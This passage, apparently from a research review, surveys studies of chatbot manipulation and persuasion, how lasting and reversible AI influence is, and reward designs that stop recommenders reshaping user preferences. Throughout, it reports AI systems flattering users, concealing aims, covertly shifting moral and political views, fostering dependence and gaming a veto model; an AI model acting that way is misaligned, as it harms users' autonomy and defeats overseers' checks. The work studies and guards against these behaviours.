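The main source of error is that judges and people often disagree about what counts. Akbulut and colleagues first tested their judge on clear examples that outside academics had labelled, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They then tested it on replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which included many borderline cases and no obviously innocent ones. It matched ordinary people's labels on these only 57.3% of the time.

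Experts who reviewed a small number of the difficult cases agreed more with the judge (0.15) than with the ordinary people (−0.046), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had a more stable idea of manipulation. But both scores are low, so it seems more accurate to say that nobody agreed much about the hard cases. Training could make this worse if a system learned to avoid the clear examples and moved towards the cases on which judges are least reliable.

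Using simulated users in place of people causes further errors. When Akbulut and colleagues had Gemini talk to simulated users, the judge found manipulative tactics in 64.5% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. Both rates are more than twice those in conversations with people. Some of the simulated users were told to resist, which may have drawn more pressure from the model than real participants did.

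### Scores from simulated conversations

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 13 models. It used 1,000 situations in which a user asks for help, divided equally between emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, purchases and life planning. GPT-4o played the user for four turns. A version of GPT-4o also judged the conversations, based on the tested model's replies and the private reasoning that model wrote before them. The judge rated 15 tactics from 0 to 10, in three broad classes: distorting information, exploiting emotions and hiding strategic aims.

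Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. The most common tactics were a form of flattery and two kinds of strategic concealment. In the 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying facts or persisting in a falsehood. Yue and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages such open tactics and leaves subtler ones in place. Nearly every model would therefore pass under a rule that covered only blatant lies.

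They also scored how well the simulated user resisted. Averaged by model and type of situation, this score had a correlation of −0.89 with the total manipulation score, so more manipulation went with less resistance. Because the users were simulated, this strong correlation isn't evidence that the tactics work on people. The same judge also appears to have produced both scores from the same conversations, so judging a conversation manipulative could easily have lowered the resistance score. Akbulut and colleagues studied real participants and found no such clear relationship.

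In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) avoided unreliable judges by using fixed rules to identify manipulation. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models in six kinds of task. In a sales task, for instance, a scripted buyer asks five factual questions and a program compares the answers with the true record of the product. In a bargaining task, a model counts as manipulative if it overstates how much it values a resource by more than 10%. For each task, they varied the instructions (from forbidding manipulation to allowing it), the size of the incentive and how far success depended on manipulation.

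A model's rank in one task barely predicted its rank in another. The average rank correlation between pairs of the first five tasks was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The most manipulative model in a debate was the least manipulative in sales. If this holds more widely, a company can't test a chatbot in one setting and assume it will behave similarly elsewhere.

The rank correlation calls for caution because, with only six models, two swapped places can change it a lot. The tasks also measure different things. The debate score measures efficacy, or how far a panel of jurors moves towards a false claim, while the sales score measures propensity by counting false and misleading answers. Efficacy and propensity also diverge when models talk to real people, so some of the inconsistency may come from the measurements rather than the models.

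The conditions that increased manipulation also varied by task. In tasks where a model could gain by distorting facts, the most important condition was how much it needed manipulation to succeed, as when an honest answer would lose the sale of a defective product. In tasks about commitments and actions, instructions or incentives mattered more. Zaman and colleagues found this pattern in five tasks and then correctly predicted it for the sixth, in which an assistant sorting email had a hidden instruction to bury certain messages. The difference between the two kinds of task was not statistically significant after they accounted for the small number of tasks, so the successful prediction is better evidence for the pattern.

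HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 benchmark by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, scores good conduct as well as bad. It rates whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Scoring good conduct is useful for a training penalty because a chatbot could avoid every manipulative tactic by becoming evasive and still fail to help anyone think. But language models write the questions and rate the replies, so a high score is evidence of how the assistant responds and doesn't show whether users learned anything or made their own decisions.

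### Predicting how far a belief will move

A penalty on influence would need an estimate of how much each conversation changes the user. Asking users to rate their beliefs before and after every chat isn't practical, so a model would have to predict the change from the text. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested how well models can make this prediction.

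In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Groups differed in whether the assistant had a hidden harmful aim, a hidden benevolent aim or no hidden aim, and in whether it had a profile of the user. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

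The researchers first tried four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Most of the scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was correlated clearly with the size of the change, and the correlation was just 0.137. The detectors may still identify manipulative language well, since a text can contain it without changing anyone's beliefs. But a penalty based on them would target manipulative language rather than changes in belief.

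Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the user's first rating, and asked them to predict the user's second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the detectors achieved. Adding the user's demographics and personality scores made little consistent difference.

The predictions were still poor for individual people. GPT-4o did best, with an average error of 14.3 points, but always predicting no change would have given an average error of about 16, because beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, up or down. Most of the other models did about as well as this baseline, and Llama 3.1 did slightly worse when it was given no profile. The models could to some extent rank conversations by how much they had moved people, but could not predict the size of the change.

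A penalty can still work when individual predictions are wrong, because training averages over many conversations and errors in opposite directions cancel out. The models' average errors were much smaller than their individual errors, at no more than three points. But averaging helps only if the errors are unrelated to what the chatbot does, and training would tend to make them related. A chatbot that loses reward for predicted change can gain by finding messages that change people more than the predictor expects, much as the booking chatbot got round its veto model.

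Accuracy already showed signs of being uneven. GPT-4o's predictions correlated most strongly with actual change (0.54) when the assistant had a harmful aim and a profile of the user. All four models did worst when the assistant had a profile and a benevolent aim, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Shen and colleagues suspect that overt pressure is easier to recognise. If so, a penalty would work best against obvious manipulation and might be inaccurate for a tutor or a supportive friend.

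A before-and-after difference can also include changes that would have happened without the conversation, since someone who thinks about investing for ten minutes may change her rating on her own. An experiment can estimate influence for a group by randomly assigning who has the conversation. But nobody observes what a particular user would have said without it, so there is no correct answer to train the predictor on.

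## Measuring whether influence lasts and can be undone

A rating taken straight after a conversation may reflect a passing impression or the start of a change that lasts for years. To tell which, researchers have to stop the system, assess the same people again later and try to reverse the change. Several recent studies followed up with participants weeks or months later, but none of those described here tested how hard the change was to undo.

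### What a test needs

People who are already lonely may be more likely to download a companion app, so a survey that finds its users lonelier than other people can't show that the app made them lonelier. Random assignment avoids this problem because chance determines who uses the system. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, calls randomised trials the gold standard for this reason among others. Automated tests examine only a model's replies, but the model's effect also depends on who the user is, what they already thought and how long they have used it.

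The trial also needs a comparison group, because people change anyway. Ideally, this group spends the same amount of time discussing the subject with a neutral chatbot, so that both groups have thought about it.

Next, people have to stop using the system before the trial measures whether its influence lasts. If they are still using it, a steady effect could mean either that the change is durable or that the system keeps renewing it. In the conspiracy example, the recommender kept Bob in his influenced state by showing him more conspiracy content at every step.

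Researchers then need at least two delayed follow-ups to see whether any remaining effect is still fading. Finally, they need to try to reverse the effect, for example by giving people accurate information, arranging a conversation with someone who disagrees, or debriefing them (explaining what the system was trying to do). They should again choose at random who gets the correction, and include some people from the comparison group.

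### The share left and the effort to reverse

Two quantities summarise the results of such a test. One is the share of the initial effect that is left at time t after the system stops:

share left = (Iₜ − Cₜ) / (I₀ − C₀)

Here I is the average in the influenced group and C is the average in the comparison group. The other quantity is the reversal effort, the smallest amount of correction that brings the influenced group back to the comparison group's position and keeps it there. Researchers could measure it in sessions, hours or money.

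Suppose two chatbots each persuade people that a supplement prevents headaches. Chatbot B also tells them that doctors are hiding the evidence. Everyone rates their belief in the supplement from 0 to 100, and the comparison group stays at 44 after the first month. (The numbers are invented.)

| Group | Before | When the chats end | A month later | After one correction session | After five sessions |
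|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 40 | 42 | 44 | No correction | No correction |
| Chatbot A | 40 | 62 | 54 | 44 | Not needed |
| Chatbot B | 40 | 62 | 52 | 50 | 44 |

Both chatbots have an initial effect of 20 points. After a month, 10 points (50%) are left for chatbot A and 8 (40%) for chatbot B. Without the comparison group, chatbot A would seem to have kept 14 points out of 22, or 64%. Chatbot A did slightly more lasting damage judged by the share left, but one session undoes its effect, while chatbot B's takes five because its users distrust the people correcting them.

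Even if 100% of the effect remains after a month, that doesn't prove the influence is irreversible, because nobody may have challenged the belief in that time. A low percentage doesn't prove the influence is reversible either. If 40% of the average effect remains, everyone may have kept 40% of the change, or 40% of people may have kept all of it and no argument would change their minds.

The reversal effort depends on which corrections the researchers try, so a failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work. The correction itself also influences people. If the same session moved people in the neutral group from 44 to 36, it would be pushing everyone towards disbelief, and chatbot A's users might be back at 44 only because two opposite pushes had cancelled out. Researchers would need to check again later, since the belief could return as the correction wore off.

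### Political views after a month

The largest trial with a delayed follow-up tested political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

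A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their views again. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect persisted in one set of conversations and 42% in another. The immediate effect was roughly nine points, so three or four points remained.

A single follow-up at one month doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the result fits two different patterns equally well. If views drifted back at a constant rate, the lapse rate d from the earlier model would be about 3% a day, and almost none of the effect would remain after a year. If instead some people dropped their new view within days and the rest kept it for good, about 40% of the effect would remain after one year and after ten.

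Hackenburg and colleagues also debriefed everyone at the end of the first session, so the remaining effect lasted beyond the debriefing. Because the trial had no comparison group without a debriefing, it can't show how much of the effect the debriefing reversed. The size of the remaining effect also doesn't show why people kept their new views. A language model used for fact-checking rated 81% of the claims across the three experiments as accurate, so some people may have kept their views because of a good argument and others because of a false statistic.

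### Undoing a belief that came from elsewhere

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, used a chatbot to weaken beliefs that people had formed before the experiment. Over three rounds of conversation, GPT-4 Turbo offered each person tailored evidence about a conspiracy theory they believed, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the discussed theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect remained two months later. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell.

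The journal Science issued a warning about the paper because its description of how the researchers had screened participants didn't match their published analysis, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers say the findings still stand after a reanalysis, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second, and they still report a reduction in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Only the first study followed up with participants, at ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from at most 748 people.

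This experiment comes closer to a reversal test than the others, because the conversation was meant to undo a belief. Conspiracy beliefs are notoriously persistent, but a single conversation weakened them, even among people whose beliefs were deeply entrenched. This is good evidence that how long a belief lasts can be a poor guide to how hard it is to reverse. However, about four fifths of the average belief remained. Nobody knows what these people would have thought if they had never encountered the theory, so the trial can't show how much more correction would have returned them to that position.

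The change was arguably welcome, at least where the evidence was accurate, but a penalty on all lasting changes would discourage it, along with good teaching.

### Moral judgements after two weeks

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgements rather than political opinions or conspiracy theories, which rest partly on facts. They recruited 54 young adults in Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. The other 53 rated the immorality of eight short scenarios from 1 to 9. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance.

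After rating each scenario, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating without revealing that it was doing so. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. In the other four rounds, it chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each scenario again immediately after the conversation, and 47 of them rated the scenarios once more after 14 to 16 days.

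| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatted about something neutral | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues conclude that the shifts lasted and even grew. They base the growth on Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between averages as a multiple of the spread in the ratings. In their abstract, d ranges from 0.735 to 1.576 straight after the chat and from 1.038 to 2.069 two weeks later. (The main text gives the largest figure as 2.269.)

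The evidence for growth is weak. Neither the stricter nor the more lenient ratings changed significantly between the second and third measurements. Applying the usual formula for d to the published averages and spreads for the stricter condition gives about 0.95 both times. In the lenient condition, ratings had fallen by 0.50 after the chat and by 0.67 two weeks later, but ratings in the neutral condition had also fallen, by 0.03 and 0.20. Subtracting the neutral condition's falls leaves 0.47 both times.

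Even this comparison may overstate the chatbot's effect. People who give an unusually high rating tend to give a more ordinary one next time (regression to the mean). Because the chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating, regression would move most ratings in the direction it argued for. The researchers therefore compared the lenient condition with only those neutral scenarios that people had first rated above 5. These neutral ratings held steady during the session but fell over the next two weeks, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed, so the share of the effect that remained after two weeks was probably below 100%.

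Their most direct test combines both directions and compares the persuasive chats with the neutral ones. After two weeks, d was 0.413, with a p-value of 0.043 after two outliers were removed. This is modest evidence from a small sample that a five-minute chat can still affect a moral rating two weeks later. It doesn't show that participants' moral values changed in general. The chats also changed how much punishment people recommended, but overall that effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

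Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues infer that participants were unaware of the influence. This inference is weak because people can notice that someone is pushing them and still find the arguments convincing. The chatbot was also instructed to raise relevant considerations, such as the harm done or the pressure the person was under, so some participants may have kept their new rating because they had thought harder about the case. Teng and colleagues describe no debriefing or attempt to change the ratings back.

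### Wanting more while liking it less

The user state also includes attachment, which matters more than opinions for companion chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user, while the coldest was formal and distant.

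The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions of the model, and each person talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the model was. Every Friday they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers used to measure separation distress.

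In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. But separation distress averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions and rose faster with them over the month. People's sense that the model understood them fell. At the end, those who had used warm versions rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A moderately warm version produced the strongest attachment, since the warmest one put some people off.

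Gausen's summary of this in her talk, that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, slightly overstates what the trial measured. The researchers fixed the number of sessions, so participants couldn't choose to have more, and they measured "wanting" through reported sadness and stated intentions. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The only behavioural measure was whether people spent extra time saying goodbye to it. Overall, 44% did, but the rate didn't differ clearly between the warm and cold versions taken together.

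Kirk and colleagues also found that for 23% of participants, liking fell while separation distress rose, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one extra person shows it for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also personal. The pattern records only the direction in which two ratings moved over four weeks, so it doesn't establish that these people meet any clinical test for addiction. The warm versions had no detectable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing.

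These results suggest that the earlier argument about how far ahead training looks depends on what training rewards. Ratings of a single conversation with a warm chatbot would overestimate how much people will like it a month later, so a longer horizon would help if the reward were enjoyment. If the reward were return visits, a longer horizon could make things worse, because people may come back to something they no longer enjoy much.

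The trial ended too early to test whether the influence was irreversible. The researchers took their last measurements from daily users in the final session, just as they were losing access to the chatbot. Sadness at that point might last for months or disappear over a weekend.

A parallel trial did include a withdrawal period, in which 1,506 other people had one session and then answered questions after a month without the chatbot. By then, the warm versions had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship. But the researchers hadn't asked these people about it straight after the session, so we can't calculate how much of any initial effect remained, or tell whether there was no effect at all or one that faded.

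### Conversations outside the laboratory

Trials can't show how often troubling influence happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-protecting method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for "disempowerment potential". Their examples include the chatbot emphatically agreeing with a user who believes others are persecuting him, giving firm moral verdicts on people it knows only from the user's account, and writing an entire personal message that the user then appears to send word for word.

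Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. They were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The rate of disempowerment potential rose over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of it.

The higher approval ratings matter for training because they suggest that some of what happened with simulated users also happens with real ones. But the comparison is observational. Someone who wants validation may both prompt the chatbot to give it and rate the response highly, and grateful people with serious personal problems may give higher ratings than people fixing a spreadsheet. The rise over time might come from changes in the model, in who uses it or in what they ask about.

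The word "potential" also matters because a transcript ends when the user stops typing. Sharma and colleagues can identify a reply that might distort a user's view of reality, but they can't tell from the transcript whether the user believed it the next morning, whether the user would have believed the same thing without Claude, or whether a friend later talked the user out of it.

### The missing reversal step

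Between them, these studies include every part of the test except a measured attempt to reverse what a chatbot had done.

| Study | Random assignment | Time without the system before the last measurement | Measured reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views | Yes | One month | No |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Yes | Two months | Only of beliefs formed earlier |
| Moral judgements | Not for the direction of persuasion | About two weeks | No |
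| Daily companion use | Yes | None | No |
| Claude conversations | No | Not applicable | No |

None of the trials followed people for years either. They used a few short conversations or a month of daily ones, and we can't safely extrapolate from these to a habit formed over a decade. The most worrying cases, such as someone who has relied on a chatbot for every difficult decision since she was sixteen, remain unmeasured.

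Researchers could add a modest reversal test with little extra work, because they often give participants a correction anyway. Kirk and colleagues ended their trial with a debriefing that explained its purpose to everyone and offered advice about relationships with AI. A similar trial could debrief half the participants immediately and the other half two weeks later, and survey everyone just before the second debriefing. The difference between the two groups would show how much of the influence one debriefing undoes. Delaying it would be an ethical problem if the chatbot had taught people something harmful, so researchers would have to use mild forms of influence. The results might not carry over to severe ones.

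To study effects over years, researchers would probably have to rely on people who give up a chatbot by choice or lose it when a company closes or changes the service. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of users distressed by such changes. People who quit or lose a chatbot aren't a random sample, and few will have answered a questionnaire before they started using it, so it is hard to know what a reversal should return them to. To get a proper answer, a company would have to start measuring when people first sign up, and it would probably have replaced the model several times by the time the results arrived.

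## Judging a system by preferences it did not shape

Bob's recommender gains by turning him into a conspiracy theorist because he then scores its recommendations by his new preferences. Several researchers have proposed scoring them instead by the preferences he had at the start, or by those he would have developed without the system. The system might still change him, but his new opinions would no longer raise its reward. Nobody can observe the preferences he would have developed without the system, so developers have to estimate them.

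### Learning how preferences change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt at this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change its users. Their only data were records of what earlier recommenders had shown people and what those people had chosen.

The researchers describe a user's preferences at step t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item of content as another list, x. Her engagement with an item is the product uₜ · x, which is high when the item suits her tastes. The records show only what she chose, so the researchers assume a rule that connects her choices to her tastes. The chance that she picks an item rises with e^(β uₜ · x), so she usually, but not always, picks what she likes best, and β sets how consistently she does so.

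They then train a neural network on the records to estimate a user's next preferences from her past recommendations and choices. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of what she will pick next, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. The network is never given anyone's preferences, but it can predict choices better if it has learned how preferences change.

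To test a recommender without deploying it, the researchers start from a user's real history. The network estimates her next preferences, the new recommender offers a list of items, and the choice rule simulates her pick. The researchers add that pick to her history and repeat the process for as many steps as they like. They run many simulations for many users to forecast how the population's tastes would change.

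The forecast can fail if the new recommender produces histories unlike any in the records, such as forty gambling videos in a row. Carroll and colleagues expect that real companies have used enough different recommenders to have varied data. The choice rule is another weak point, because it treats a click on a misleading headline as evidence that the user likes such headlines.

### Safe shifts

A forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. The researchers name a few changes that they more or less trust, which they call "safe shifts", instead of listing bad ones. They treat a large departure from these safe shifts as a reason to investigate.

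The simplest safe shift is no shift, where the user keeps her initial preferences, u₀. This is crude, since people's tastes change anyway. The other safe shift is how her preferences would change naturally, ideally if she could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Nobody can observe this, so the researchers instead use how her preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random.

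They measure the distance between the shifts a recommender causes and the safe ones as the expected value of

Σₜ (uₜ · xₜ − uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ · xₜ)

where xₜ is the item the user picks under the recommender they are testing. The first product is how engaging she finds the item, and the second is how engaging she would have found the same item if her preferences had followed the safe course. If a recommender has taught her to love gambling videos and now shows her little else, the first product is high and the second is low. The measure ignores changes in taste that make no difference to how she would rate the items she picked.

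For training, the researchers turn this into a reward with three terms at each step:

uₜ · xₜ + ν₁(u₀ · xₜ) + ν₂(uₜʳⁿᵈ · xₜ)

Here uₜʳⁿᵈ stands for her preferences under the random recommender, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights that the developers choose. An item now earns a high reward only if the user's unchanged versions would have liked it too. The changed user still contributes a third of the score when the weights are equal, so the incentive weakens but doesn't disappear. For example, an item that the changed user rates at 10 and the other two versions rate at −4 still earns 2.

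### Results with simulated users

The researchers tested this on simulated users so they could compare their estimates with the true preferences. They represented each user's preferences as a direction on a circle, starting near 130° for everyone. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° chose more predictably and were therefore easier to engage, which gave a far-sighted recommender an incentive to shift users' preferences toward those angles. Preferences changed according to a model from economics in which people gradually adopt tastes that suit what they expect to be offered.

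The table gives the average total scores of four recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with equal weights in the penalised versions.

| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under a random recommender | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Far-sighted, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
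| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Far-sighted, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by driving users to one region of the circle, where they chose things they would not have liked earlier. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. With the penalty, the far-sighted recommender kept users much closer to both safe shifts.

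The penalised recommender also lost 30% of its engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree. The recommender's high sum is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the recommender was trained to maximise that sum.

A company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the more realistic test used the learned model throughout. A far-sighted recommender trained against that model with the penalty achieved a true sum of 15.52, almost as good as the 16.05 achieved above by training with known preferences. One trained without the penalty achieved 3.36.

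The model was less reliable for checking the result. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. It also estimated that users who had developed under the random recommender would have given the unpenalised recommender's content a score of 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was close, at 15.15. The model ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was. A company comparing several candidates would have picked the right one, but one that approved anything with an estimated sum above 5 would have released both.

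These users are far simpler than people, whose preferences depend on beliefs about the world. The researchers also chose a setting in which manipulation would earn more engagement. In a separate paper two years later, Carroll and colleagues still listed analysis with real human data as future work.

### Cutting the path through the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the changed user's score altogether. They start from a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the system's decisions and its reward. In a simple diagram of a video recommender, two chains lead from decision to reward:

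- recommendation → click
- recommendation → user's tastes → later clicks

In the first chain, the user clicks on a good video with the tastes she already has. In the second, the video changes her tastes, and her new tastes lead her to click more.

Roughly, a system has an instrumental control incentive over a user's tastes if it could get a different reward by setting those tastes independently of its other effects. In a diagram, this incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision through the user's tastes to the reward. Developers can't stop videos from affecting people, but they can calculate the reward in training as though one of those arrows were missing.

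To judge a system by preferences it did not shape, designers first choose a default action, ā, such as a recommendation from a simple system they trust. They simulate how the user's tastes, Z, would develop after the default, and record the result, Z(ā). Then they simulate the action under consideration, a, but calculate the clicks from the recorded tastes. Ordinary training uses the reward U(a, Z(a)), whereas this method uses U(a, Z(ā)).

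In Bob's case, ten steps of conspiracy content score 800 in ordinary training. If the default is to do nothing, the recorded Bob stays natural and scores each of those steps at −100, for a total of −1,000. Leaving him alone scores 100, so that is now the best policy.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to obtain the recorded tastes. Developers can simulate a default policy, assume a rule for how tastes usually drift, or freeze the user's current tastes. An older proposal uses the third method, learning a model of someone's preferences and then scoring the system with a frozen copy.

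No experiment can directly measure U(a, Z(ā)) over more than one step, because it combines the effects of two different actions on the same person. Developers need a simulator or further assumptions to estimate it, so any errors in their user model also affect the method's results.

They also have to decide which parts of the user to protect. The paper calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its ideal state is hard to define, and gives political beliefs as an example. In a test on a news site, the researchers treated readers' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, on the assumption that it is fair to earn loyalty through good service. That assumption is reasonable for a newspaper, but for a companion chatbot, loyalty and dependence may be the same thing, and leaving loyalty unprotected would leave in place the most worrying incentive, which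 is to make users dependent.

### No incentive is not the same as no change

In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. It gets a reward of 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short path, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because its reward is calculated as though the person were still in the way.

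If the second agent sometimes moves at random and knocks the person into the river by accident, it then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues say designers often want this, since the agent adapts to events without using the person as a means. This behaviour is less reassuring when the accident affects someone's mind. The calculation restarts from the user's present state at every step, so a recommender that accidentally gets a user hooked on gambling videos can go on earning clicks from the habit.

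They tested the path-specific objective on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Over 100 runs, the objective slowed the drift in readers' preferences without making the predictions noticeably less accurate, and it added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations caused more drift, because an accurate system keeps showing each reader the same topic.

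The system narrowed people's tastes even though it had no incentive to do so. The method makes a system safe only if the user's state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. The researchers compare this to a puzzle box that opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. However, they know of no way to prove stability, and they describe a plausible case where it fails. The content that most interests a user, given her present view of the world, might also radicalise her, and a path-specific system would show it to her because she would click on it today.

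### Eight choices of judge

The two 2022 methods are among many possible ways to decide whose preferences should count. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues compared eight, including the real-time reward used in Bob's case.

| Objective | Who scores the system | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user as she is at each step | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The user as she is at the end, for every step | Any change earns reward if the final version approves |
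| Initial reward | The user as she was at the start | Lock-in, and sometimes a push away from her initial preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as she would have become without the system | No help in improving on that course, and sometimes a push away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user as she is at each step, but the system may not alter how she develops | Often allows only inaction |
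| Myopic reward | The user as she is now, for the next step only | Some influence is rewarded at once, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the developers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the system could bring about | Often allows only inaction |

Under final reward, influenced Bob scores the first step too. This removes the initial penalty that might have protected him, so changing him increases the reward even over a single step. Final reward may still seem wise, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

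Privileged reward would work if developers could identify the version of the user whose preferences should be used to judge the system. One candidate is the person she would be if she knew more and thought faster, but nobody can collect ratings from that person.

The path-specific objective and the 2022 penalty are both most similar to the natural shifts reward, so they share its weaknesses. For example, a system scored by preferences it didn't shape may, surprisingly, still push someone away from those preferences.

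### The poet who didn't want to be one

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

In the paper, Derek the poet scores each step of encouragement at −10. Suppose that ambitious Derek scores it at 10 and scores a step without poetry at 0. Ten steps as a poet are then worth 100 by his initial preferences and −100 by those he has as a poet. A system trained on his initial preferences will get him to become a poet and keep him one for as many steps as training counts.

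This calculation doesn't reward the system for changing Derek's mind, because his new preferences don't enter the score. He changes because the life that his old preferences rank highest also gives him different ones. Scoring the outcome by the preferences he would have developed naturally doesn't help, since without the system he would have stayed ambitious. For the same reason, a path-specific objective that protects his preferences would still favour the encouragement.

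The system has no instrumental control incentive over Derek's preferences, but it does have an influence incentive, because every policy that maximises its reward changes him. Checking for an influence incentive is the broader test, and it seems more useful here because Derek's misery is just as predictable whether or not it contributes to the reward.

The assistant's treatment of Derek is less obviously bad than the recommender's treatment of Bob, because some people would choose to be unhappy poets and would thank whoever pushed them. But the system keeps pushing after Derek has tried the life and wants to stop, which is harder to defend. It ignores his objections because it has no reason to count them.

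Some objectives do badly in only one of the two cases, Derek's or Bob's. Real-time reward leaves Derek alone, because his misery counts as it happens, but turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Initial reward protects Bob but fails Derek. Of the eight objectives, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone whichever version they start from, because under these two the system does nothing.

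### Lock-in

Judging a system by users' initial preferences can also lead it to stop people from changing when they should. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences. It will then show him conspiracy content at every step. If he later drifts back to his natural state by chance and objects to the content, the system will influence him again, because it is still scored by his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term others use for the possibility that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place.

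A therapy chatbot could do the same less dramatically. If the developers model a man's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will learn to encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have begun to question them.

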